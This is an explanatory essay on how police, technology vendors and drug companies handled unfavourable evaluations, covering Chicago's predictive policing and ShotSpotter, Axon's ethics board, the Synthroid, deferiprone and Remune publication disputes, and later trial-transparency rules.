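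The inspectors judged the scores unreliable because they were out of date and based partly on wrong data. A few records showed people committing crimes after they had died. The only training material for commanders described Version 3. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16% were confirmed gang members. The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. People who had received a Custom Notification could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. The county sheriff had access to the scores, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received scores or were told whether someone had one, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see them.

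The police had already shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. They had spent $3.8 million in grants without a plan to keep the model running, and by August 2019 they had not obtained the algorithm from the university. The programme ran for another three years after RAND's findings, so the findings are unlikely to have ended it. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the National Academies' account of the 2024 workshop, includes another explanation from Andrew Ferguson, who stressed that community organizing helped end such programmes in both Chicago and Los Angeles.

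The Los Angeles programme, Operation LASER, ended more quickly, after an inspector general's audit found no strong evidence that it reduced crime. The audit followed complaints from local activists. Police had scored "chronic offenders" and added a point for every contact with an officer, so stopping someone made officers more likely to stop them again.

Hollywood, one of the RAND study's three authors, remains critical of Chicago's models but thinks the public misunderstood them. He says they mostly predicted who would be shot, while critics treated them as lists of future criminals. His description of how the models worked is fair, though the police did use them to look for suspects.

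### Two measurements of ShotSpotter

Chicago also bought ShotSpotter, a network of microphones designed to detect gunfire. When the microphones pick up a bang, software locates its source by comparing when and from what angle the sound reached each one. A company employee then listens to the recording and alerts the police if it sounds like a gun. Chicago signed a three-year contract for $33 million in 2018 and became the company's largest customer.

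ShotSpotter, since renamed SoundThinking, chose and paid the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to review the accuracy of its gunshot detection system. Edgeworth put the accuracy at 97%. It counted only the mistakes that police customers had reported, both false alerts and missed gunfire, and treated the remaining alerts as correct.

Chicago's inspector general started a separate inquiry that neither the vendor nor the police had commissioned. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that sent officers to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The share rises to 10.9% if the roughly one-sixth of alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded. Only 2.1% of alerts were directly linked to a documented stop of a person.

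The two results are compatible. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts. Officers find shell casings or a victim at 100 of the scenes, find nothing at 890, and report ten alerts to the company as mistakes. By Edgeworth's method, the system would be 99% accurate, while the inspector general's would show that 10% of alerts produced evidence. The difference comes from the 890 scenes where officers found nothing. Some of those alerts were probably real gunfire from a shooter who drove away and others were probably fireworks, but neither method can separate them.

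SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects to the idea that the other 91% of alerts were false. The company is right that someone may have fired a gun even if no casing was found. Some news coverage blurred this distinction. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) said only about 4,500 incidents "resulted in gun-related crime", which goes further than the inspectors' wording. Babwin's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* (2021) more carefully reported that the system rarely produced evidence of such crime.

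SoundThinking argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, but this is circular if the question is whether the alerts are accurate. Edgeworth's method has a similar weakness, because it counts an alert as correct unless an officer reports an error. An officer who finds an empty street has little reason to report an error and often can't tell whether there was one. A better test would be to fire real guns and set off fireworks at known times and places, without telling the company's reviewers which was which.

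For a city deciding whether to renew its contract, the inspector general's figure is more useful than the vendor's, even though it does not measure accuracy. At the contract price, Chicago was paying roughly $3,400 for each alert that produced evidence of a gun crime, not counting officers' time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also cited outside research, in which a study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides and one in St. Louis found no significant reduction in crime. The strongest evidence in the system's favour was that residents of Washington, DC, called the emergency number for only about one in eight incidents of gunfire.

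The inspectors also reported that some officers had begun to treat people differently in areas with frequent alerts, and to mention the number of alerts there when writing up a stop. An alert that leads to no evidence may still make the next person on that street look more suspicious, an effect that an accuracy figure would not measure.

In December 2020, eight months before the report, the city had extended the contract to August 2023, so the findings came too late for the decision they could most easily have informed. The report gave opponents of ShotSpotter a memorable number, but the city kept the system going beyond August 2023, and the contract ended only after voters had elected a new mayor. Brandon Johnson, who had promised during his 2023 campaign to end the contract, announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew it. The service stopped that September despite opposition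 from many city council members.

### Axon's ethics board

In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, appointed an AI ethics board of outside experts to advise it rather than evaluate its products. The board gave opinions on what the company should build, but did not test products or measure their effects. Its members could see plans early, but Axon was free to ignore their advice.

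Axon sometimes followed the board's advice, as in 2019, when it agreed not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited pilot of police drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had just rejected.

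Within days nine members, a majority of the board, resigned. Their resignations led Axon to pause the drone project, at least for the moment, which they had been unable to do by voting. But the people who had objected most strongly no longer had any say in whether Axon would restart it. The company later set up a new advisory council.

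## How did drug companies respond when researchers they had funded reported bad results?

The police forces and vendors in the previous cases disputed or ignored unwelcome findings, but none blocked the release of a finished report. In three well-documented disputes, however, a drug company paid academics to test its product and then tried to keep them from disclosing what they found. The contracts differed, and so did the universities' willingness to defend their staff.

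### The Synthroid study

Levothyroxine is a synthetic thyroid hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little. Synthroid, launched in 1958, was the first brand, and by the 1990s it had about 84% of an American market worth $600 million a year. Its manufacturer claimed that the cheaper versions on sale were not equivalent, but nobody had run an adequate trial to test this.

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company had reason to expect a good result, because Dong had published a letter the year before favouring two brands, including Synthroid. Both sides expected Synthroid to prove superior, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Drummond Rennie worked at UCSF and was a deputy editor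 of JAMA, which eventually published the study, so he was not a detached observer, but he draws on letters from both sides. Dong later told *The Nation* that her team got the money because positive results were likely.

The company paid $250,000 for a study of whether Synthroid, another brand and two generic versions were bioequivalent. Bioequivalent products deliver the same amount of the drug into the bloodstream at the same speed, within limits that regulators set.

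Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of the four products for at least six weeks, in random order. This crossover design let the researchers compare each woman with herself, so differences in age or weight between patients could not distort the result. The random order kept leftover hormone from one product from consistently favouring the next. The researchers did not know which product each woman was taking. They measured the total amount of hormone in the blood over time, its peak and how long it took to reach that peak.

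By the end of 1990, Dong and her colleagues had found that all four products were bioequivalent under the general criteria of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They calculated that switching patients away from Synthroid might save $356 million a year.

### Four years of objections

Boots Pharmaceuticals had taken over Flint by then. Its staff had visited the study about three times a year and raised only small problems. After seeing the results, Boots sent scores of complaints to the university's chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several heads of department. It also alleged ethical breaches, but did not reply when the university asked for specifics it could investigate. Two university inquiries found only minor problems. An internal university memo described the company's behaviour as "harassment".

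The company, by then part of Knoll Pharmaceuticals, was still making five main scientific objections in December 1996, when it met the regulator. The FDA's *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) record them:

- The researchers had not first established that the tablets were equivalent in content, and their laboratory test was faulty.
- Seventeen patients lacked the two blood tests that the protocol required before enrolment.
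- Nobody had controlled for the effect of meals on the doses and blood samples.
- Tablet counts showed that patients had not taken the medicine as instructed.
- The researchers had not properly assessed patients' reports of symptoms.

Dong answered Boots's complaints in a long letter in March 1994. The university concluded that her team had complied fully with the contract and that Boots had known about the minor departures from the plan. Boots had agreed beforehand to the statistical methods it later criticised, and some of its complaints were about steps the protocol had never required.

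These answers address the charge of misconduct better than they do the scientific doubts. Missed tablets and badly timed meals can obscure a small difference between products, particularly in a study of 22 people, even if the sponsor approved the plan. Rennie also acknowledged that average levels of thyrotropin, an important long-term measure of treatment, were similar for the four products but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone changing brands. John Nicoloff, a doctor at the University of Southern California, advised patients to stay on the product they were already taking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say*. Doctors could have debated these questions in 1991 if they had been able to read the study.

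### A clause that nobody had checked

Dong and six colleagues sent their paper to JAMA in April 1994 with a letter explaining that Boots had funded the work and was very critical of it. Five experts reviewed the paper, and some disclosed that they were consultants to Boots. The journal accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it on 13 January.

Under the contract Dong had signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". This veto broke the university's rules, which gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment and another 60 if it wanted to file a patent application. But the university did not require central review of such contracts until 1993, and Dong had assumed the wording was routine. A university lawyer had reassured her that clauses like this had never prevented publication.

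Then a new lawyer took over the case. Boots was trying to sell its drug business, and any damages claim could be very large. The university advised the researchers to withdraw the paper and said it would not defend them if Boots sued.

Rennie describes two ways of reading the clause. On the narrow reading, Dong had signed away the right to publish, and the contract bound her even though she had signed it without the university's permission. Any attempt to escape it would fail in court. If she published against the university's advice, the university would also no longer have to defend her. UCSF adopted this view in 1995.

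The broader reading takes into account that Flint had hired a university, where researchers have a duty to publish, and not a commercial testing laboratory. The clause was incompatible with the university's regulations and with the purpose of the rest of the contract, so a judge might have refused to enforce it. UCSF could have sought a declaratory judgment, in which a court rules on what a contract means. It suggested this to the researchers, but they feared a long court battle and still expected to face any later lawsuit alone. Nobody went to court, so no judge decided between the two readings.

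Rennie preferred the broader reading and doubted that Boots would have sued, because of the bad publicity. His doubt about a lawsuit was a guess, and it now looks too optimistic, since another company brought a claim against the same university five years later. The narrow reading may also have been correct, because the wording was clear. But the university did not have to be certain of winning to offer its staff a defence, and without that offer Boots could enforce its veto merely by appearing ready to sue.

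Sponsors often had less drastic powers too. Rennie cites a Carnegie Mellon survey of university-industry research centres, in which 35% of signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let it delay publication.

### The company publishes the data itself

In July 1995, six months after Dong withdrew her paper, the company published her results. Gilbert Mayor, who had monitored the study for Boots, wrote the 16-page article with two colleagues. They did not acknowledge the people who had done the research, and they listed 18 "major study limitations". The article appeared in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, a new journal where Mayor was an associate editor.

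Mayor and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by correcting for each patient's baseline hormone level. They agreed that the four products were bioequivalent on the unadjusted figures, but called them "therapeutically inequivalent" after the correction.

Suppose a patient's baseline is six units of hormone, and one tablet raises it to ten units and another to nine. The totals differ by 10%, but the increases, four units and three, differ by 25%. Subtracting the baseline makes any percentage gap between products look larger. The correction has some logic, since doctors want to know how much hormone the tablet supplies. But Dong's team had considered it inappropriate, partly because it produced negative amounts of hormone, which are impossible.

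The company published its own version of the analysis while using its veto to keep the original out of print. A sponsor is entitled to publish a rival analysis, and readers benefit when they can read both. Rennie adds that the company's article would have made it impossible for any journal to publish Dong's paper afterwards, because journals do not normally print results already published elsewhere.

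The company's silence about Dong's study also helped its marketing. In 1992 Mayor and another Boots researcher had published a study of healthy volunteers who absorbed Synthroid differently from a rival brand. It followed them for 48 hours, although half of a dose of levothyroxine is still in the body after 7.6 days. They wrote that a real test of bioequivalence would need long-term treatment of patients with underactive thyroids. Dong had already done such a test, and the company had her results. But in July 1995 it told the FDA that it knew of no study, published or even conducted, that met those criteria, and it dismissed Dong's work as worthless.

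### How the Synthroid paper came out

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story on 25 April 1996. Carter Eckert, Knoll's president, told the newspaper he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". On 7 November the FDA wrote to Knoll, saying the company had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. The agency objected that Knoll had used the 1992 article in its marketing without disclosing contradictory results it held. Eckert met UCSF's chancellor on 25 November, and Knoll agreed not to block publication, though it continued to reject both Dong's conclusions and the FDA's analysis.

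The FDA had objected to the 1992 article as early as August 1994, so journalists did not start its inquiry. But the threat from the FDA became much more serious once the story was public, and Olson (1997), in *Researchers battle manufacturer*, says the agency intervened after the press coverage. The FDA had no power to enforce academic freedom and could act only because the company had made a marketing claim that the hidden study contradicted.

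JAMA published the paper on 16 April 1997, unchanged from the version it had set in type more than two years earlier. The same issue included Knoll's apology for blocking the paper, a letter from the company disputing the conclusions, and replies from Dong's team.

By August, Knoll had tentatively agreed to pay up to $135 million to settle more than 60 class actions by patients who said they had overpaid, according to *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users* (Grace, 1997). The deal still needed a court's approval. The Nation later put the company's offer at close to $100 million and considered it a small fraction of the profits from Synthroid during the years of suppression.

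The Los Angeles Times estimated that the delay might have cost American consumers more than $2 billion. This assumes that doctors would have switched their patients as soon as they saw the results, but they did not in 1997. Four months after publication, Knoll told Grace that sales had not changed. Eckert later said that sales were growing rapidly and that "our position has been validated". The Nation blames the company for surrounding the study with controversy before anyone could read it. Brand loyalty may have mattered just as much, since some patients did not trust generics and doctors gave them the brand they asked for.

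### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and the University of Toronto, treated people with thalassemia, an inherited disorder that requires regular blood transfusions. The transfusions overload the body with iron, which damages the organs. The standard drug for removing the iron was difficult to take. Deferiprone (L1) came as a pill, and Olivieri's early results with it were good. In 1993, the Canadian drug company Apotex agreed to sponsor her trials.

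In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from a long-term trial that deferiprone was losing its effect. Apotex disagreed, but the hospital's research ethics board, which protects people in trials, told her to inform the patients. On 20 May she submitted revised consent forms and sent the company a copy. Four days later Apotex ended both of its Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

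The Canadian Association of University Teachers later commissioned an inquiry that compared Olivieri's three contracts with Apotex. The first, for a trial comparing deferiprone with the standard drug, let Apotex control the data until a year after the trial ended, which university policy allowed. The second was a consulting agreement for a safety trial abroad, with a three-year restriction that the policy did not allow. The third covered the long-term trial and had no confidentiality clause.

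Olivieri found the risk in data from the long-term trial. But *Constraints of interest* (Phillips and Hoey, 1998) quotes a passage from Apotex's letter of 24 May that invoked the consulting agreement, which covered a different trial in which she had no patients. The CAUT inquiry found that Apotex had no contractual basis for its warnings about the long-term data, and that this seems to have played no part in the dispute at the time. The threat still had some effect, because Olivieri's lawyers took it seriously and in 1997 she withdrew a conference paper on their advice.

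Apotex maintained that this was a scientific disagreement and that it could not let patients receive information it considered wrong. Its vice-president, Michael Spino, wrote that the company could not justify keeping a lead investigator who did not believe the drug worked. Phillips and Hoey replied that this condition would rule out most trial researchers, because the purpose of a trial is to discover whether a drug works. The CAUT inquiry added that investigators must tell the people taking a drug about a risk as soon as they have a reasonable basis for suspecting it. The inquiry's argument is persuasive, because patients who hear about a disputed risk can still choose to continue, and some of Olivieri's did. Apotex's own expert panel recommended restarting the trials, but the company refused.

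In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. Apotex sent her more warnings against disclosing it, but she told her patients and the regulators anyway.

At a conference in Malta that April, an Apotex employee presented two summaries that used data from the same trials and found deferiprone effective and safe. Their senior author was Gideon Koren, who had run the trials with Olivieri. The summaries did not disclose that Apotex was funding his research. When Olivieri learned of them, she resubmitted the paper she had withdrawn and presented it at the same conference. Her full results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998.

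Neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support during this time. Her legal help came from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organization for doctors. Meanwhile, the university was negotiating a donation from Apotex, and in the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $30 million for the university and its teaching hospitals. The administrators who could have defended Olivieri had a strong reason to avoid a fight with Apotex, though that does not prove the money influenced anyone.

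### The inquiries that disagreed

After the dispute became public in 1998, the hospital hired Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba to review it. Naimark reported in December that Olivieri had failed to tell the ethics board promptly about the liver risk. The CAUT inquiry concluded in October 2001 that she had no duty to tell the board.

They disagreed mainly because they differed on whether the long-term trial still existed in early 1997. Naimark and two associates held that Apotex had withdrawn only its sponsorship, so the trial continued under the board's authority. The CAUT inquiry's three members respond in detail in Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002), *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*. They point out that Apotex had a contractual right to end the trial, told the Canadian regulator it had done so and took back its supplies of the drug. Patients who stayed on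 deferiprone then received it through an emergency programme outside the board's authority. Naimark and his associates later acknowledged that they had not known about the contract for the long-term trial, which makes their account much less convincing.

Both inquiries came from interested parties. The hospital commissioned Naimark to examine a dispute about its own conduct, and Olivieri declined to take part. CAUT had been helping Olivieri since November 1998, before it set up its own inquiry, and the hospital, the university and Apotex did not cooperate with that inquiry. Its three members worked without pay. A critic in CAUT's *Olivieri Report Deemed One-Sided, Anti-Business* complained that they had failed to address the central ethical problem.

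The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates the province's doctors, was further removed from the dispute. The hospital had referred several allegations to it, including one that Olivieri had performed unnecessary liver biopsies. In December 2001, after consulting an independent expert panel, the college decided that no action was warranted and called her advice on biopsies "commendable". It did not rule on whether she should have reported to the ethics board, but Thompson and colleagues note that Naimark's team had by then failed to find conclusive evidence that she was required to.

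Koren had given evidence against Olivieri to the hospital's inquiries. He had also sent anonymous letters disparaging her and her supporters, and denied it until DNA evidence identified him. The hospital and university disciplined him for gross misconduct in April 2000.

Deferiprone did reach the market. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Biopharmaceutics Reviews* show that the regulator sent back the 2006 American application in 2009 and received a new submission in 2011. According to The Pharma Letter's *Chiesi turns Ferriprox distribution deal into acquisition* (2020), the drug is for thalassemia patients whose existing iron-removal treatment is inadequate. Apotex's *Canadian Scientists Honored for Role in Breakthrough Drug* (2017) calls it life-saving and celebrates a humanitarian award for Spino, the executive who had sent Olivieri the legal warnings. The drug may well have saved lives,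 but its approval does not show that Olivieri was wrong to warn patients, because a medicine can help people who have no good alternative and still carry risks they should know about.

### James Kahn and Remune

UCSF faced another dispute with a sponsor soon after the Synthroid paper came out. The Immune Response Corporation, a Californian biotechnology company, had developed Remune from inactivated HIV, hoping it would strengthen the immune systems of people already infected. James Kahn of UCSF and Stephen Lagakos, a Harvard biostatistician, led a trial at 77 medical centres with 2,527 patients, half of whom received a placebo. In May 1999 an independent monitoring board found no sign of clinical benefit and recommended stopping the trial early, and the company agreed.

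After the result was known, the company refused to release the final data unless the researchers included analyses it specified and gave it authority to approve all publications, according to UCSF (2000). The researchers decided to publish without the final data. They estimated that the interim data already included 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression.

UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000) gives the university's account of the next few months. Kahn's team sent the company a draft on 4 July 2000, received comments on 8 August and returned a revised version that incorporated some of them. On 1 September the company began arbitration, a private alternative to a court case, to block publication. JAMA published the paper on 1 November anyway. The company demanded between $7 million and $10 million from Kahn and the university.

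The scientific argument was about 250 patients who had given blood more often than the rest. The company said HIV levels had fallen more steeply in those who took Remune. Kahn's team found no significant difference using the method in the protocol, and said the company had picked favourable time points after seeing the data. Kahn called this "data dredging" (Gottlieb, 2000, *Immune Response Corporation tried to block report on failure of Remune*).

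Researchers fix their method in advance because making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing and someone compares the treatment and control groups at ten time points, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one apparent success would be about 40%. Repeated measurements of the same patients are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

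Ronald Moss, a vice-president of Immune Response, told Gottlieb that the company objected only because the paper left out important evidence of immune activity. Attkisson reports in *The Controversy Over Remune* that the company also claimed Kahn had broken a confidentiality agreement and needed its approval to publish. According to BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*, the company also argued that all the doctors in the trial should have reviewed the manuscript. That argument is hard to take seriously if UCSF is right that the company had repeatedly refused to give Kahn the doctors' names and addresses.

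The best argument on the company's side came from James, a journalist who covered AIDS treatments, in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*. James points out that the trial's designers had expected 6% of patients a year to develop an AIDS-defining condition or die. By the original definition only 0.73% did, because other HIV drugs had improved so much. Among 2,500 patients, that is about 18 cases a year instead of the expected 150. James argues that with so few cases the trial might have missed a real benefit, and that the press should have called the result inconclusive instead of reporting that the treatment had failed.

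This is a fair criticism of the headlines and of Kahn's own statement that the study "showed a product did not work". But it does not justify keeping the study out of print, and James also thought the company was wrong to take legal action. Patients deciding whether to join other Remune trials had good reason to want to know even an inconclusive result.

The arbitration ended with no award to the company, according to *Scientific secrecy and 'spin'* (2005). The proceedings were private, so we don't know whether the arbitrators agreed with the university that the contract allowed publication or rejected the company's claim for some other reason. While the case was pending, the law firm Wiggin and Dana concluded in *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001) that the company could not prevent publication "despite an agreement to the contrary".

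Immune Response's shares fell 23% in a day when it announced the arbitration, cutting its market value by $39.4 million. It also faced a lawsuit alleging that it had misled the public about Remune's effectiveness to manipulate its share price. UCSF says the company had announced an antiviral effect in May 1999, so investors and patients saw the company's version of the results first.

### What broke each deadlock

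| | Synthroid | Deferiprone | Remune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Publication veto | No confidentiality clause for the trial that revealed the risks | Each side claimed that it supported them |
| What got the results out | Press coverage and pressure from the FDA | The researcher's defiance, with lawyers from a doctors' defence organization | The researchers' defiance, with their university and JAMA behind them |
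| Time from finding to full paper | More than six years | About two and a half years | About 18 months |
| Cost to the researchers | Years of accusations and a withdrawn paper | Legal threats, investigations and the temporary loss of a post | A claim for $7–10 million, and no access to the final data |
| Cost to the company | A tentative settlement of up to $135 million | A long public dispute | A fall in its share price and a failed claim |

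JAMA was willing to publish both the Synthroid and Remune papers, but it could help only authors who were prepared to risk a lawsuit. It could do nothing for Dong once she had withdrawn the Synthroid paper.

Colleagues' efforts to help the researchers had mixed success. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against writing to the company to ask it to allow publication. Rennie told The Nation that, according to three people who were there, one member had warned against killing "the golden goose". In Toronto, four of the hospital's scientists campaigned for Olivieri and helped make the dispute public. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as director of its programme for inherited blood disorders. Foreign scientists, CAUT, the faculty association and the university administration intervened, and an agreement restored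 her authority within three weeks. The agreement also gave her the legal protection she had needed in May 1996. The hospital promised to pay her legal costs up to $150,000 and to take responsibility for them if Apotex sued her over her findings, according to McMaster University's *The Greatest Academic Scandal of Our Era*.

The clearest contrast is between UCSF's two decisions. In 1995 it told Dong she would be on her own, and the paper went unpublished for more than two years. In 2000 it defended Kahn's right to publish, filed a counterclaim and demanded that the company hand over the missing data. Kahn probably had a better contract, and the university had also learned the harm done by abandoning its staff, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the change. Leading medical journals adopted joint rules against sponsor control of publication in 2001, when UCSF had already backed Kahn.

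## What rules did medicine adopt to protect adverse results, and have they worked?

One clause in a contract kept Betty Dong's Synthroid study from being published, and no rule outside the contract required anyone to release the results. Medicine now has such rules at several stages of a trial. Universities restrict what their staff may sign, journals set conditions for publishing a paper, public registers list a trial before it enrols patients, and laws in the United States and the European Union require sponsors to post results. These rules have made it harder to hide a trial completely, but they have done less to stop sponsors from controlling what researchers write.

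### University bans on vetoes

A university can refuse any contract that lets the sponsor veto publication and offer a short review period instead, as the rules at Dong's university already required.

In 2004 Michelle Mello of the Harvard School of Public Health and two colleagues asked research administrators at 122 American medical schools which clauses they would accept in contracts with corporate sponsors. Health Care Renewal's *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) reports that 107 replied, or 91% of the schools that did clinical research. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) notes that about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it.

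Many schools were more permissive about other kinds of influence, which Croasdale (2005) treats as the survey's main warning in *Drug trial agreements called into question*. Half would allow the company to write the journal article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. A sponsor that drafts the paper needs a veto much less. Mello's team also relied on what administrators told them, because they could not examine the contracts.

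### The journal editors' statement

A university that insists on strict terms may lose the trial to a laxer university or a commercial research firm. By 2000, commercial firms were receiving 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States, according to *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, a joint editorial by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) that first appeared in September 2001. The editors wrote that researchers accepted "draconian" terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else.

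The editors of 11 journals, including *The Lancet*, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, therefore said they would not review or publish studies, wherever they took place, if the terms allowed the sponsor "sole control of the data or to withhold publication". Authors would have to disclose the sponsor's role. Many of the journals would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming that they had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The editorial cites the Remune paper and Rennie's account of the Synthroid dispute.

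This rule works best before anyone knows the results. A company signing a contract usually hopes for a favourable paper in a leading journal, so if a veto would make that paper unpublishable, the company has a reason to leave the veto out. But if it keeps the veto and the trial goes badly, it no longer wants a paper, and the journals have no leverage over it.

The formal guidelines printed with the editorial were also less strict than the editorial. They said editors "may choose not to consider" an article if a sponsor had asserted control over publication, and they encouraged but did not require editors to look at contracts.

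Contracts did not quickly change to match the rules. Duke University researchers surveyed 108 American medical schools about their agreements in a study published in 2002. At the typical school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed that researchers reporting on a multi-hospital trial could see all of its data, according to Duke Health. The figure was 50% for institutions that coordinated such trials. Most agreements did give researchers the data from their own hospital, but a doctor with only one hospital's results cannot check the overall conclusion.

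### What the trial documents say

Three other studies went beyond surveys and read trial protocols, the detailed plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee for approval.

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) examined 88 protocols for industry trials in Denmark, half from 1994–95 and half from 2004. Kasenda and colleagues studied 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. In the most recent study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to get documents for 42 Danish trials from 2012–13.

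| Study | Trials counted | Approved | Sponsor could restrict or review publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 industry trials | 1994–95 | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 industry trials | 2004 | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 456 trials whose protocols mentioned a publication agreement | 2000–03 | 393 (86%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 32 trials with full industry sponsorship | 2012–13 | 29 (91%) |

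The percentages include ordinary review rights as well as vetoes, so they overstate how often sponsors could block publication. Kasenda's team had planned to count the two separately but found the wording of many protocols too ambiguous. The broad count helps explain how 85% of American medical schools could say they rejected sponsor control while 86% of the protocols contained some form of it. The schools were also in a different country, and administrators may have described their policies as stricter than they were in practice. The clearest figure for vetoes alone comes from Gøtzsche's study, in which sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

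Kasenda's 86% also leaves out 191 protocols that did not mention publication. If none of those trials had a restriction, the share would fall to 61%. The true figure is probably higher than 61%, since a separate contract could contain restrictions that the protocol omitted.

Most of the published papers did not disclose these restrictions. Kasenda's team found journal articles for 240 of the trials with a documented restriction. Of these, 177 (74%) did not mention any publication agreement, 45 disclosed the restriction and 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish. Altogether, 25 papers in this comparison suggested that there were no constraints, and the protocols contradicted 18 of them. Gøtzsche's team found no disclosure in the papers from the 1994–95 trials.

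We don't know how often sponsors used these powers. Kasenda's team did not ask the researchers whether a company had blocked or changed anything. They found a published paper for 61% of the trials with a restriction and 72% of those without one, but the second group had only 39 trials, too few to rule out chance. Sponsors can also influence papers without any clause, since two thirds of all the papers the team found had at least one company employee as an author.

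The Danish figures barely changed between 1994 and 2013, despite the 2001 statement. Paludan-Müller's team also found that none of the consent forms for the 30 trials with publication restrictions told patients about the restrictions. People often join trials to help future patients, so they might well care whether a company can delay the results. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the protocols, which prevented them from publishing detailed examples. The trials they examined are now more than 13 years old, so these studies cannot show whether such clauses are still common, though it is reasonable to suspect that they are.

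### Registering a trial before it starts

Trial registration lists a trial and its design in a public database before the trial begins, because journals can't protect a study they don't know about. Psychiatric News (2005) describes an agreement between journals and drug companies to register all drug trials beyond the first phase, so that readers could compare the published report with the original plan.

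Registration does not oblige anyone to release a trial's results, but it makes it possible to notice when a completed trial has published none. It also makes changes to the analysis visible. In the Remune dispute, James Kahn accused the company of choosing favourable time points after seeing the data. If a register lists the main measurement and its timing in advance, anyone who checks can spot such a switch.

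The registries can be hard to use even for specialists. Paludan-Müller's team could not find 794 of the 1,401 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved over 15 months. The missing trials may have been registered, because the committees' website gave limited information for matching them, but a member of the public would have had the same difficulty.

### A legal duty to report

A law that requires sponsors to post trial results can override a private contract, because it binds the sponsor whatever the researchers have signed. If such a law had covered Dong's trial, Boots would have had to post the results while it was still disputing them with her.

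The United States passed a reporting law in 2007, but it was not effectively in force for all the trials it covers until January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. The institute, at the University of Oxford, tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

The European Union began with a guideline. In 2018, Oxford researchers found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 European trials that were due to have reported them. Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* notes that companies reported results more often than universities and hospitals did, so commercial suppression cannot fully explain the missing results.

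A stronger European law took effect in 2022. Its Article 37 makes sponsors legally responsible for reporting results, normally within 12 months of a trial's end. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) confirms this responsibility. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Till Bruckner, who runs a blog for the trial transparency campaign group TranspariMED, describes the first study of how sponsors responded to the law. Of 234 trials with results due, 116 had reported on time and 20 late, while 98 had not made substantive results public.

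The new on-time rate is 50%. Including late reports, as the 2018 study did, the rate rose from 50% to 58%, a modest improvement for a change from a guideline to a law.

Reporting may have improved since the earlier study, which put the share of due trials without substantive results at 42%. After 20 health groups complained in June 2026, the European Medicines Agency promised action and began publishing a quarterly compliance rate. Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026) reports that, in the agency's latest figures, results are missing for less than 10% of due trials.

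Part of the gap may be real progress, because the agency now sends more reminders and tells national regulators which trials are overdue. Some of it may come from deadline extensions, which outsiders cannot fully see. The two figures may also measure different things. Regulators do not appear to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires, and earlier research found documents without basic outcome data. A report that gives doctors no results could therefore still raise the official rate.

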